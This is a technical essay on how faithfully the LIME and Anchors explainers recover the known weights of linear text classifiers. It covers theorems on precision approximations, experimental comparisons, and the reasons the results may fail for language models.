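For a linear classifier, Lopardo and colleagues estimate an anchor's precision with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times in the document and that the anchor contains $a_j$ of these occurrences. Each of the other $m_j - a_j$ occurrences survives with probability 1/2. The number of occurrences in a random copy therefore has a mean of $(m_j + a_j)/2$ and a variance of $(m_j - a_j)/4$. Each occurrence adds $\lambda_j v_j$ to the score, which is the word's weight times its inverse document frequency. If the document has many distinct words, the total score roughly follows a bell curve, and the precision is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

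$$L(A) = \frac{-\lambda_0 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}.$$

The numerator is the negative of the average score, and the denominator is the standard deviation. The further the average copy lies on the positive side of the boundary, the lower $L(A)$ and the higher the precision.

With both occurrences of "good" as the anchor, the three-word review has an average score of 2.91 and a standard deviation of 2.52, so $L$ is −1.15 and the estimated precision is 0.88. The true precision is 1, because two occurrences of "good" outweigh "refund" even when "refund" is kept. Three distinct words are too few for a good approximation.

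Lopardo and colleagues then show which anchor an exhaustive search selects if it uses this estimate in place of the true precision. According to their theorem, the search selects only words with positive weights, in descending order of $\lambda_j v_j$. It includes all occurrences of one word before moving on to the next, and stops when the estimated precision reaches 0.95. The theorem requires the constant $\lambda_0$ to be greater than minus half the document's score. The "Reelpost" classifier with a constant of −4 violates this condition, since the document's score is 2.5 and the constant would have to be greater than −1.25.

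This order does not depend on how often a word occurs, so it differs from LIME's. Suppose a tag occurs five times and adds 1 to the score each time, while "excellent" occurs once and adds 2. LIME puts the tag first because it contributes 5 in total, but Anchors picks "excellent" first because it adds more per occurrence. Researchers who compare Anchors with known weights therefore need to rank the words by $\lambda_j v_j$, not by total contribution.

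The proof has a gap in its treatment of negative words. Lopardo and colleagues argue that removing a negative word from an anchor always lowers $L$. Removing it does raise the average score, but it also increases the standard deviation, which can outweigh the first effect. Consider a document with a constant of zero, 40 words that add about 1 each, and one word that subtracts 10. $L$ is −3.16 for an anchor containing only the negative word and −2.63 for an anchor containing only one positive word. Both anchors pass the threshold, and the search would select the negative word, which the theorem rules out. The exact precision is higher for the positive word (0.9997) than for the negative one (0.9989), so the error comes from the normal approximation.

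A later proof, in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025), does not need the approximation. It applies to linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, where an explanation fixes some features and a fair coin flip sets each of the others. The paper proves that no explanation with $k$ features is more precise than the one that fixes the $k$ features most favourable to the prediction. Anchors' default sampling fits this description if every occurrence of a word counts as a separate feature and the TF-IDF values are not normalised. Then the order by $\lambda_j v_j$ is exactly right for documents of any length, even if some weights are zero. If the constant is zero, the result also covers normalised values, because dividing a score by a positive number does not change its sign.

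Subercaseaux and colleagues also show how much a short explanation can omit. In one example, a feature has a weight of 1,000, another 999 features have a weight of 1 each, and the classifier outputs yes if the total is at least 1,250. When all the features are present, the first one alone explains the output with a precision above 0.999999. But the other 999 supply about half of the total, and the classifier would output no if fewer than 250 of them were present. An auditor could miss a cue in the same way if it consisted of many weak signals, such as a writing style. The length of an explanation is also an unreliable guide, because they prove that for some linear classifiers, a slightly higher threshold multiplies the required length by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

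### How much the guarantees cover

Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem states how many copies are enough to bring LIME's coefficients within a distance $\epsilon$ of their limit, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$. If the classifier's output is a probability, the number is

$$n \ge 2^9 \cdot 70^4\, d^9\, e^{10/\nu^2}\, \frac{\ln(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

At the default bandwidth $\nu = 0.25$, the exponential factor is $e^{160}$, or about $3 \times 10^{69}$. For a review with 30 distinct words, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about $6 \times 10^{95}$ copies, while LIME uses 5,000. Even with an infinite bandwidth, the theorem would require about $2 \times 10^{26}$.

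Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the required number of copies becomes unreasonably large, and they suspect that a better proof would reduce its dependence on $d$. In their experiments, the coefficients did not scatter visibly more in longer reviews. The theorem is still useful because it proves that a limit exists, and the exact formula gives its value. Experiments are needed to determine how close 5,000 copies come to the limit, and an auditor can estimate the scatter on any classifier by running LIME several times.

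For Anchors, the difficulty is relating the estimated precision to the true one. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, a search with one of these precisions returns the same anchor as a search with the other at a slightly stricter threshold. When the first search uses the default threshold, the two precisions must differ by less than 0.0125 for every candidate anchor. The best anchor in that search must have a precision of at least 0.9875, and any equally short rival that passes the threshold must have a precision of at most 0.9625.

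Their bound on the error of the normal approximation is

$$\frac{7.15\,r^3\,q^{3/2}}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $r$ is the largest value of $\lambda_j v_j$ in the document divided by the smallest, ignoring signs, and $q$ is the same ratio for the word counts $m_j$. Neither ratio can be smaller than 1, so the bound is at least $7.15/\sqrt{d}$. To get it below 0.0125, a document needs more than 327,000 distinct words. The restaurant reviews in Lopardo and colleagues' experiments have 11 words on average, and their Yelp reviews have 133. For 133 distinct words, the bound is 0.62 at best, which is of little use for a precision that has to lie between 0 and 1.

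Unequal weights make the bound much larger. If the largest value of $\lambda_j v_j$ is ten times the smallest, the bound grows by a factor of 1,000, reaching about 2.8 million for the three-word review. If any weight is zero, the bound is undefined because the smallest value is in the denominator, and classifiers commonly ignore some of the words in a document.

Lopardo and colleagues reply that the approximation is much better in practice than the bound suggests. They simulated documents with random weights, in which each word occurred one to ten times, and compared the formula with 100,000 random copies. The fit was very good even for documents with few distinct words, provided that the anchor covered no more than half of the document. This is good evidence about typical documents, but it is less reassuring about a document with one exceptionally strong word, which normally distributed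 weights seldom produce. A strong spurious cue may be such a word, and the approximation led to the wrong anchor in the example with 40 positive words and one strong negative word.

The exact result by Subercaseaux and colleagues removes this worry for linear classifiers, but only for the best possible anchor. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the official software is not designed to find that anchor. The software also has to estimate precisions from samples. According to Lopardo and colleagues' bound, estimating the precision of every possible anchor in a 20-word text to within 0.0125, with 95% confidence, would take about 56,000 copies for each of roughly one million candidates.

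Researchers have had less success with more complicated classifiers. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, describe the result for linear models as the main positive one so far. For neural networks, there is probably no efficient algorithm for finding the shortest set of features with a given precision, and no efficient algorithm can even roughly approximate its length unless P = NP. Anchors can still return a sufficient set of words for a neural network, but nobody can guarantee that it is close to the shortest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call guarantees for simple functions "reassuring sanity checks" that do not cover the complex models for which people most need explanations. For LIME, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extends the mathematical analysis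 to a model with attention, a central component of today's language models.

Koriche and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any classifier, including a neural network. It covers linear explanations that have at most $k$ nonzero coefficients and exactly reproduce the classifier's output on the original input. The guarantee bounds how often the prediction changes on altered inputs to which the explanation assigns the same value as the original. The bound is the explanation's average squared error on altered inputs, suitably scaled, times $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$, where a larger $\sigma$ keeps the altered inputs closer to the original. For five features and $\sigma = 2$, the factor is about 1.9. The guarantee does not cover LIME's explanations because LIME's linear model need not match the classifier on the original text. It is also weak when the measured error is large, as it may be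 if the classifier is far from linear.

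## How closely the explanations match known weights in practice

In experiments on logistic regression, LIME's top-ranked word is nearly always the word that contributes most to the score. Anchors often returns other words, especially for long reviews that the classifier labels with high confidence. However, the tests of LIME reveal little about the lower half of its list, and the tests of Anchors compare its output with a ranking that Anchors is not designed to reproduce.

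### Recovering the words of a sparse classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first check of this kind in their 2016 paper on LIME. They split 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews into 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. On each set they trained a logistic regression and a decision tree, both limited to ten words for any one review, so they knew exactly which words mattered. They let each explainer name up to ten words per review and scored it by its *recall*, the share of the true words that it named, averaged over the test reviews.

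LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with three baselines. One picked ten words at random. Another, called Parzen, approximated the classifier with a smooth function and picked the words with the steepest gradients. Its recall was low because this approximation is difficult with a large vocabulary. The third, a greedy procedure, removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. It did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its altered copies of a review also lack the words that would otherwise keep the prediction from changing.

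Recall is a lenient measure. If a classifier uses four words of a review, a list of those four and six irrelevant ones scores 100%, whatever their order or signs. Limiting the classifiers to ten words per review also guaranteed that all the true words would fit on the list. An ordinary logistic regression gives a nonzero weight to thousands of words, so far more than ten words in a review can affect its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 15,000 altered copies per review, three times the software's default, and tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation.

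In a second experiment, the sizes of the coefficients mattered. The researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user saw only the explanation, subtracted the coefficients of the untrustworthy words, and distrusted the prediction if LIME's linear model then gave a different answer. For a logistic regression without the ten-word cap, decisions based on LIME had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.6 out of 100 on both sets of reviews, compared with 84.0 and 87.0 for Parzen. LIME did almost as well on a random forest whose inputs were averaged word embeddings, scoring 96.2 and 96.1. But the correct answers came from deleting words, which is also how LIME makes its copies, so the experiment could not reveal errors that the deletions themselves cause.

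### Comparing the top-ranked words

Lopardo and Garreau tested both methods on logistic models with TF-IDF values, using restaurant reviews, Yelp reviews and IMDB film reviews. They measured agreement by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words two sets share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If an anchor consists of "superb" and "plot", and the two words with the largest contributions are "superb" and "moving", the sets share one word out of three, so the similarity is 1/3. A one-word anchor is compared with only one word, so its similarity can only be 0 or 1.

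Users cannot fix the length of an anchor in advance, so Lopardo and Garreau used each anchor's length as the number of words to compare. For a two-word anchor, they compared both the anchor and LIME's top two words with the two words that contributed most.

| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: average similarity | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors: average similarity | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
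| LIME: seconds per review | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Anchors: seconds per review | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

LIME's scores on Yelp averaged 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.22. That is about the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with this average ($\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.22$), and the maximum occurs only when every score is 0 or 1. Nearly every review must therefore have scored 0 or 1, as expected if most anchors had a single word. If so, LIME's 0.95 mainly means that its first word was the right one in about 95% of reviews.

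That is a good result, but it reveals little about the fifth or eighth word on the list, where a weaker spurious cue might be. The 2016 recall test covered the whole list, but only for classifiers that used very few words. The best evidence about the lower ranks in an ordinary linear model comes from Mardaoui and Garreau, who found that LIME's coefficients were close to 1.36 times the contributions but showed this for only a few reviews.

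Anchors' scores are low next to LIME's but far better than chance. A word picked at random from a review with 100 distinct words would be the top one only 1% of the time. Some of the gap between Anchors and LIME may come from the scoring. Lopardo and Garreau do not specify whether a word with a large negative contribution counts as important. If it does, Anchors loses points for correctly leaving out words that count against the prediction.

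### Confident predictions have many valid anchors

The 2022 comparison ranked words by their total contribution, but in theory Anchors picks them by weight times inverse document frequency. Lopardo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with that ranking. They trained logistic models that were 85% to 88% accurate and ran Anchors ten times with default settings on each review the model classified as positive.

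| Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Predicted probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Predicted probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The new ranking raised the similarity by at most 0.10. The classifier's confidence made a much larger difference. On Yelp, leaving out the confident predictions more than doubled the similarity.

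An invented classifier shows why. Suppose that it computes

$$5\,[\text{Reelpost}] + 4\,[\text{superb}] + 3\,[\text{moving}] + 2\,[\text{funny}] + 1\,[\text{fine}] - 1.5$$

and predicts "positive" when the result is above zero. A review with all five words scores 13.5. "Reelpost", "superb", "moving" and "funny" are each enough to keep the prediction positive, so each is an anchor with a precision of 1. If the program picks one of the four at random, it returns the top word a quarter of the time, and the average similarity is 0.25. Now change the constant to −4.5, which lowers the score to 10.5. "Reelpost" is still enough by itself, but the precision of "superb" falls to 0.94, because the prediction changes in the one copy out of 16 that has lost the other four words. "Reelpost" is then the only one-word anchor, and the similarity is 1.

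Lopardo and colleagues did much the same with trained classifiers. They gradually shifted the constant term to make positive predictions harder, and ran Anchors 100 times on each of several reviews. The anchors grew longer, adding words in the order the theorem predicts.

The search's shortcuts seem to matter less than these ties. Lopardo and colleagues also compared the default program with a version that evaluates every possible anchor, which took more than 24 hours to run on the Yelp reviews. For logistic models, the two versions' explanations had a similarity of 0.90 on restaurant reviews and 0.71 on Yelp, so the default explanations matched the full search much more closely than they matched the weights.

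Chance also affects which anchor is returned when a rule's precision is close to the threshold. Lopardo and Garreau used a classifier that accepts a review containing both "not" and "bad" or both "very" and "good". In one review, "very" occurred four times and the other three words once each. The anchor "good" then fails only if all four copies of "very" disappear and at least one of "not" and "bad" does too, so its precision is $1 - \frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{3}{4} \approx 0.953$. This is barely above the threshold of 0.95, and over 100 runs the program returned three different anchors: "good", "good" with "not", and "good" with "very".

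The effect of confidence can make a strong cue harder for an auditor to find. Adding a cue that favours the prediction can never lower the precision of an anchor made of other words, and often raises it, so a strong cue can increase the number of harmless-looking anchors that could be returned instead. In the example with four valid anchors, the auditor would need 11 independent runs to bring the chance of never seeing "Reelpost" below 5%. At the speed measured on IMDB reviews, that would take about six minutes per review, compared with less than a second for one run of LIME.

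### Words that the classifier ignores

Explanations can err by including superfluous words as well as by leaving words out. The word "indie" has zero weight but was in four of the ten most frequent anchors. Those ten are distinct anchors that may have been returned different numbers of times, so "indie" was not necessarily in 40% of the output. Lopardo and colleagues say its frequency was not high and that similar examples are easy to construct. They did not measure how often ignored words appear across a whole set of documents.

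LIME usually gives words the classifier ignores coefficients near zero, but Anchors does not score individual words, so an ignored word like "indie" looks as important as one that decides the prediction. An auditor can catch this mistake by adding and removing the word in a few texts, because a word with zero weight will never change the result. An omitted cue is a more serious problem, since the auditor has no reason to test a word that never appears in the explanation.

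### Whether Anchors should match the weights at all

An anchor can be correct and still have a low similarity score. Lopardo and Garreau point out that a minimal sufficient set need not consist of the most important words. In the five-word example, "funny" is a correct anchor even though its weight is less than half that of "Reelpost". Jaccard similarity with the top-ranked words doesn't measure whether an anchor is precise enough or as short as possible. Researchers could test both directly on a linear classifier, because they can work out an anchor's precision from the weights.

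This objection is correct about what the scores mean. Every one of those anchors could be valid despite the 0.22 on IMDB, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anchors gave false explanations for most of the reviews. However, the objection does not justify ignored words.

It also does little to help an auditor who wants to know everything the classifier relies on. When "not", "bad", "very" and "good" each occurred once, Anchors returned "not" and "bad" in some runs and "very" and "good" in others. Both answers are correct, but each leaves out half of the classifier's rule. LIME gave all four words the same coefficient.

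Defenders of Anchors who accept this objection can't treat high similarity as proof of validity either, because a valid anchor may overlap with the top-ranked words completely or not at all. The similarity of 0.82 on low-confidence restaurant reviews supports a theorem about which words Anchors tends to pick. To show that Anchors' rules hold, researchers would have to report how often the returned anchors reach the promised precision on fresh copies.

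### Which numbers count as the truth

Researchers also disagree about the right standard for judging methods like LIME. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, criticise the OpenXAI benchmark for comparing explanations with a logistic regression's weights. The weights are the same for every input, whereas an explanation of one prediction should depend on that input. Rahnama and colleagues instead multiply each weight by the feature's value, as Lopardo and Garreau do for text. An explainer can pass one standard and fail the other because the two can rank words differently, as they did for "good" and "refund".

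Using this standard, Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME on 40 datasets of tables rather than text. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. LIME averaged 0.885 on 20 linear regressions but only 0.258 on 20 logistic regressions. They concluded that LIME's explanations of classifiers cannot be trusted in high-stakes decisions.

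The second figure looks alarming next to LIME's results on text, which also came from logistic regression. In their experiments, Rahnama and colleagues had LIME explain the log odds, which are a plain sum in logistic regression. LIME's poor result therefore cannot come from fitting a straight line to probabilities, which they suggest as a possible reason.

The results for individual datasets suggest a different reason for the low average. On the six classification datasets that contain only numerical features, LIME's average correlation is 0.84. On the 14 that also contain categories, such as a person's occupation, it is 0.01. The researchers encoded each category as a row of 0s with a single 1. By their standard, every 0 contributes nothing, since any weight times zero is zero. But changing a 0 to a 1 could alter the prediction, so an explainer that varies the inputs may reasonably give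 that feature some importance. In text, the equivalent of a 0 is a word that the document does not contain, and LIME's text version never considers such words. Other differences between the datasets may also contribute, but the low average is weak evidence against LIME on text. On Spambase, where most of the features are word frequencies in emails, the correlation was 0.856.

How well an explanation appears to match the true importances also depends on the measure of agreement. Rahnama and colleagues give an example in which the true importances are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42 and an explanation gives 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12. The order is reversed, so the rank correlation is −1, yet the cosine similarity is 0.81. In their experiments on logistic regression, LIME scored highest by rank correlation, but a simpler method that shuffles one feature at a time scored highest by cosine similarity.

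That simpler method also did best on the deletion test, a common substitute for comparing explanations with known weights. The test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. The simpler method scored 40.7 and LIME scored 36.5, although LIME's ranking was slightly closer to the true contributions (0.258 against 0.237). The differences are small, but they show that a less accurate explanation can score higher on a deletion test even when the model is linear. Deletion tests are among the proxy measures researchers use for neural networks.

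Rahnama and colleagues advise against using their check on explanations that are not sums, and they leave Anchors' rules to future work. They suggest that the check could cover any model whose output can be rewritten as a sum with one term per feature. This appears to exclude language models, because *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers, which underlie nearly all of today's language models, cannot represent such sums.

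## Which premises of the linear results fail for language models

The best reason to expect the linear results to carry over is that a smooth neural network is almost linear near any single input. Experiments with small networks support this, but those networks take TF-IDF values as input, so they satisfy several premises of the linear results that language models do not. A language model uses word order and combinations of words, splits words into pieces, and responds to the gaps that an explainer leaves. The theory of LIME so far extends only to a very simple attention model. For some other explainers, a theorem shows that success on linear models guarantees nothing about neural ones.

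### The case for transfer

In a linear classifier, a small increase in a word's TF-IDF value changes the score by the word's weight times the increase. In a neural network, the partial derivative of the score with respect to that value differs from text to text, but for any one text it can be used in place of the weight. Lopardo and colleagues therefore predicted that Anchors would behave much the same on networks as on linear classifiers, picking words in descending order of partial derivative times inverse document frequency.

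They tested this on feed-forward networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, which were about 90% accurate. The procedure was the same as for logistic regression, but with partial derivatives in place of weights. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity, first for all positive predictions and then for those with a predicted probability below 0.85. The first row repeats the results for logistic regression.

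| Classifier | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.74 | 0.32 / 0.45 |
| 3 layers | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.45 / 0.52 |
| 10 layers | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.55 / 0.79 |
| 20 layers | 0.73 / – | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.69 |

Across all reviews, the networks scored higher than logistic regression in eight of nine comparisons, so their extra layers did not make Anchors less predictable. Similarity was mostly higher for low-confidence reviews, as with linear models. The dash presumably means that the 20-layer network almost never classified a restaurant review with low confidence.

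This is good evidence that partial derivatives predict which words Anchors returns. It is weaker evidence that the anchors are faithful, because a derivative describes only how a network's output responds to tiny changes in its input, whereas the weights of a linear classifier describe it completely.

The networks also differ greatly from language models. Their input was one TF-IDF value per word, with no information about word order. Lopardo and colleagues repeated the test on 50 restaurant reviews, using BERT to fill the gaps, and the similarity for the 3-layer network was 0.83. This does not show that the choice of replacement is harmless for a language model, because how natural a sentence is cannot affect a network whose input leaves out word order.

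A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers called an embedding, so it has a partial derivative for each of these numbers rather than one per word. The small model in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* uses 128 numbers per token. Researchers condense the 128 derivatives into one score by averaging them, adding up their absolute values, taking the length of the vector they form, or multiplying them by the embedding and adding up the products. Absolute values and lengths are never negative, so scores based on them cannot show that a word counts against a prediction. A developer who wants to use derivatives in place of weights must first choose one of these scores, and the choice can change even whether a word appears to count for or against a prediction.

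### How far the altered copies are from the original

A linear approximation is reliable only for small changes. The smallest possible deletion is a whole word, and both LIME and Anchors delete many words at once. A typical altered copy of the text is missing about half its words in Anchors and about a third in LIME, after LIME weights its copies by similarity to the original.

Suppose that a review contains six words of praise and the "Reelpost" tag, and that a network computes

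$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; n-3) + 0.8\,[\text{Reelpost}],$$

where $n$ is the number of words of praise. Functions of this kind, which are straight except for a kink, are the building blocks of many networks. Near the full review, deleting a word of praise lowers the score by 1 and deleting the tag lowers it by 0.8, so the partial derivatives put the praise first. If a coin flip decides whether each word survives, a word of praise affects the score only when at least three of the other five survive. This happens half the time, so its average effect is 0.5. The tag's effect is still 0.8. In a long review, LIME's default settings give each word of praise a coefficient of about 0.69 and the tag 0.8.

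Here the distant copies help the auditor by moving the tag to the top of the list. They would push it down if the tag were inside the kinked part and the praise outside it. In a linear classifier, a word has the same effect at every distance from the original text, so a check against known weights can't detect how far an explainer's copies are from that text.

### Word order and word pieces

TF-IDF values record how often each word occurs but not where. A linear text classifier that uses them therefore gives "not dull but funny" and "not funny but dull" the same score, while a language model can give them different scores.

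This matters less for a single explanation than when an auditor applies the explanation to other texts. LIME and Anchors leave the surviving words in their original order, so if no word is repeated, the list of surviving words determines each copy. But suppose a language model reacts to "Reelpost" only at the start of a review. Both explainers may correctly highlight the word, but neither shows that its position matters. An auditor who checks the finding by adding "Reelpost" to the end of other reviews will see no effect and may wrongly dismiss the finding.

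The linear results also assume that the explainer and the classifier use the same units of text. A TF-IDF classifier has one weight for "Reelpost", but a language model may split the word into "Reel" and "post", and its prediction may depend only on "post". That token might then also affect its predictions for reviews that contain "postcard" or "posted". LIME and Anchors remove whole words, so they would highlight a different word in each review, and the auditor would have to notice what the words have in common. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* assumes in its analysis that words and tokens coincide, and leaves cases where they differ to future work.

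### Effects that do not add up

In a linear classifier, a word's contribution to the score doesn't depend on which other words are present, apart from the effect of normalisation. Language models can combine words in ways that an additive explanation almost completely misses.

Suppose favourable reviews in the training data contain either both "Reelpost" and "verified" or neither, while unfavourable ones often contain just one. A classifier might learn to output a probability of 0.9 for "positive" if both words or neither are present, and 0.4 if only one is. For a review with both words, deleting either one lowers the output by 0.5 and reverses the prediction. But in copies of the review that already lack one of the words, deleting the other raises the output by 0.5. LIME averages over both situations. In a long review, its default settings give each word a coefficient of only about 0.13,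 and with a very large bandwidth both coefficients are close to zero. A word with a steady effect of 0.2 would rank higher.

An exhaustive version of Anchors would return both words, since together they guarantee the prediction. The actual program builds its rule one word at a time, and here every one-word rule has a precision of 0.5, the same as the empty rule. The program therefore has nothing to guide its first choice, and it may add several irrelevant words before it adds one of the pair. With a linear classifier and independent coin flips, the best two-word rule can always be built by extending the best one-word rule, so a check on such a classifier never exposes this weakness. Experiments with planted cues have measured how explainers perform on cues of more than one word.

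### A replacement token is not an absence

Replacing a word with "UNK" amounts to deleting it for a TF-IDF classifier, but a language model also processes the replacement, so the explanation measures the word's effect relative to that of its replacement.

If the tag "Reelpost" and the placeholder "UNK" each add 0.2 to a language model's score, replacing the tag with "UNK" leaves the score unchanged, and the tag looks irrelevant. If "UNK" instead subtracts 0.1, the tag appears to add 0.3, and a word that adds nothing appears to add 0.1. LIME by default deletes words instead, which avoids the placeholder but makes separated words adjacent. For example, deleting "only" from "not only funny" leaves "not funny", so LIME may credit "only" with the praise.

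### Confident models

Near a probability of 1, even strong evidence makes little difference to the output, an effect called *saturation*. Suppose a cue adds 3 to a classifier's raw score. If the score is 1, deleting the cue lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12. If the score is 8, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. Saturation also affects logistic regression, so researchers can study it on linear models by choosing texts that the classifier is sure about.

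For logistic regression, explaining the raw score avoids saturation completely, but a neural network's raw score can saturate too. Suppose a network's raw score is 5 if a review contains "Reelpost" or "excellent" or both, and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both words, deleting only one leaves the score at 5. LIME still gives each word a coefficient of about 1.85 in a long review, because it also uses copies of the review with many words deleted.

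No single distance between the copies and the original therefore suits every purpose. Changing only a word or two keeps the approximation accurate, but can miss a cue when other evidence in the text supports the same prediction. Many deletions can reveal such a cue, but they make the text less like both the original and the training data.

### Texts unlike any in the training data

A TF-IDF classifier handles a review with half its words missing like any other list of words, but "UNK excellent UNK UNK plot UNK" is a strange text to a language model. Earlier critics objected that when a prediction changes on such a text, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness is responsible. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that there is no ambiguity for a given trained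 model, because replacing the words changed the prediction. They think the problem is instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, while its reaction to strange texts may depend on other things.

Their example is a version of BERT that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with BERT's mask symbol, a placeholder for a hidden word, and sees how the output changes. The symbol never occurs in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's initial state and training settings. In an invented case, two training runs might produce models that both score "superb" at 0.9 but score the mask symbol at 0.2 and 0.8. The importance of "superb" would then be 0.7 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. More generally,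 a model may behave differently on altered texts than on natural ones.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the accuracy. They removed the same tokens in five ways:

- blocking the model's attention to them
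- inserting the mask symbol
- deleting them outright
- setting their embeddings to zero
- averaging the predictions over texts in which a language model had filled the gaps

Blocking attention and inserting the mask symbol were the best ways to remove tokens. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask symbol, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower with outright deletion than with blocked attention. Since the same original tokens were missing each time, these differences come from the removal method. Replacing the missing tokens with a language model's output was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This does not prove that the filled-in texts were unusual inputs for the classifier, because new words can also change a sentence's meaning, but it does show that fluent replacements, which Anchors offers as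 an option, are not automatically safer.

Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of every training text that keeps only 5% to 50% of its tokens and has the same label. In their experiments, this made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on SNLI texts with tokens removed and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods they tested. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. A developer could use this method before an audit, but an auditor who receives a finished model could not, because retraining would produce a different model that might rely on different cues.

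### LIME on a model with attention

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives LIME's coefficients for a classifier that has some of the machinery of a language model. It has a single layer with several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes an attention weight $\alpha_t$ for every position $t$ in the text and a vector $v_t$ from the token there. It multiplies the two, adds up the results and applies a final set of weights $W$. The classifier averages the heads' outputs. For one head and a word that occurs once, at position $t$, the formula is approximately

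$$\beta \approx c\,W\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{\text{UNK},t}\, v_{\text{UNK},t}\right).$$

The coefficient is thus proportional to what the word contributes minus what "UNK" would contribute in its place. This is the closest counterpart so far to the result for linear classifiers, and it confirms that LIME's coefficient depends on the replacement token. It also shows an advantage of LIME over reading off the attention weights. If a word gets a lot of attention but the final weights cancel its effect, that effect adds nothing to LIME's coefficient.

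The theorem gives $c$ as 3/2, but the correct value appears to be 1. If every position always receives the same attention, the output is a sum with one term per word, so LIME's linear model fits it perfectly and each coefficient must equal the word's contribution minus that of "UNK". The discrepancy seems to come from a step in the proof that assumes a particular word survived but still treats every number of deletions as equally likely, when the word's survival makes small numbers more likely. The mistake scales all coefficients by the same factor, so their ranking and signs still hold.

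A more serious limitation is the theorem's assumption that the text is short compared with the model's window (the maximum number of tokens it can read) and that the unused positions also receive attention. Replacing a few words then hardly changes how much attention the others get, so the words' effects are nearly additive. Language models normally give unused positions no attention, so reducing attention to one word increases attention to others. Suppose three words get equal attention and have values of 2, 1 and 0, which gives an output of 1, their average. Blocking attention to the third word raises the output to 1.5, although that word's own value is zero.

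The theorem also assumes that no word is repeated and that the model has only one layer. With more layers, the approximation errors could accumulate. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* includes an experiment with six layers, in which LIME's coefficients for one review, ignoring signs, had a correlation of 0.672 with the average attention in the first layer. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because it covers a single review and the paper argues that attention weights are a poor guide to what a model uses. The analysis does not cover Anchors.

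### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular explainers can be no better than random guessing at detecting whether a model depends on a feature. The main theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a reference input.

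The proof relies on these scores also depending on how the model behaves far from the input. With a single feature, completeness makes the score equal to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the reference inputs. A model that always outputs zero therefore gets the same score, zero, as a model that rises steeply through zero at the input but averages zero over the reference inputs, although only the second is sensitive to the feature. If an auditor's rule flags every sensitive model with a probability of at least 80%, it must also flag some insensitive models with at least that probability.

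The theorem does not cover LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues list among the methods that do not satisfy the two conditions. LIME's coefficients need not add up to the required difference, because its linear model only has to fit the altered copies well on average. The theorem does not cover Anchors either, because Anchors returns a rule rather than a set of scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as a limit on every feature-attribution method, which is too broad. The theorem also concerns features that vary continuously, unlike a word, which is either present or absent.

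The theorem still matters for checks on models with known weights. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods they compare recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients would pass a check on linear models but could still fail completely on a neural network. LIME and Anchors would need some further property to justify more confidence in them.

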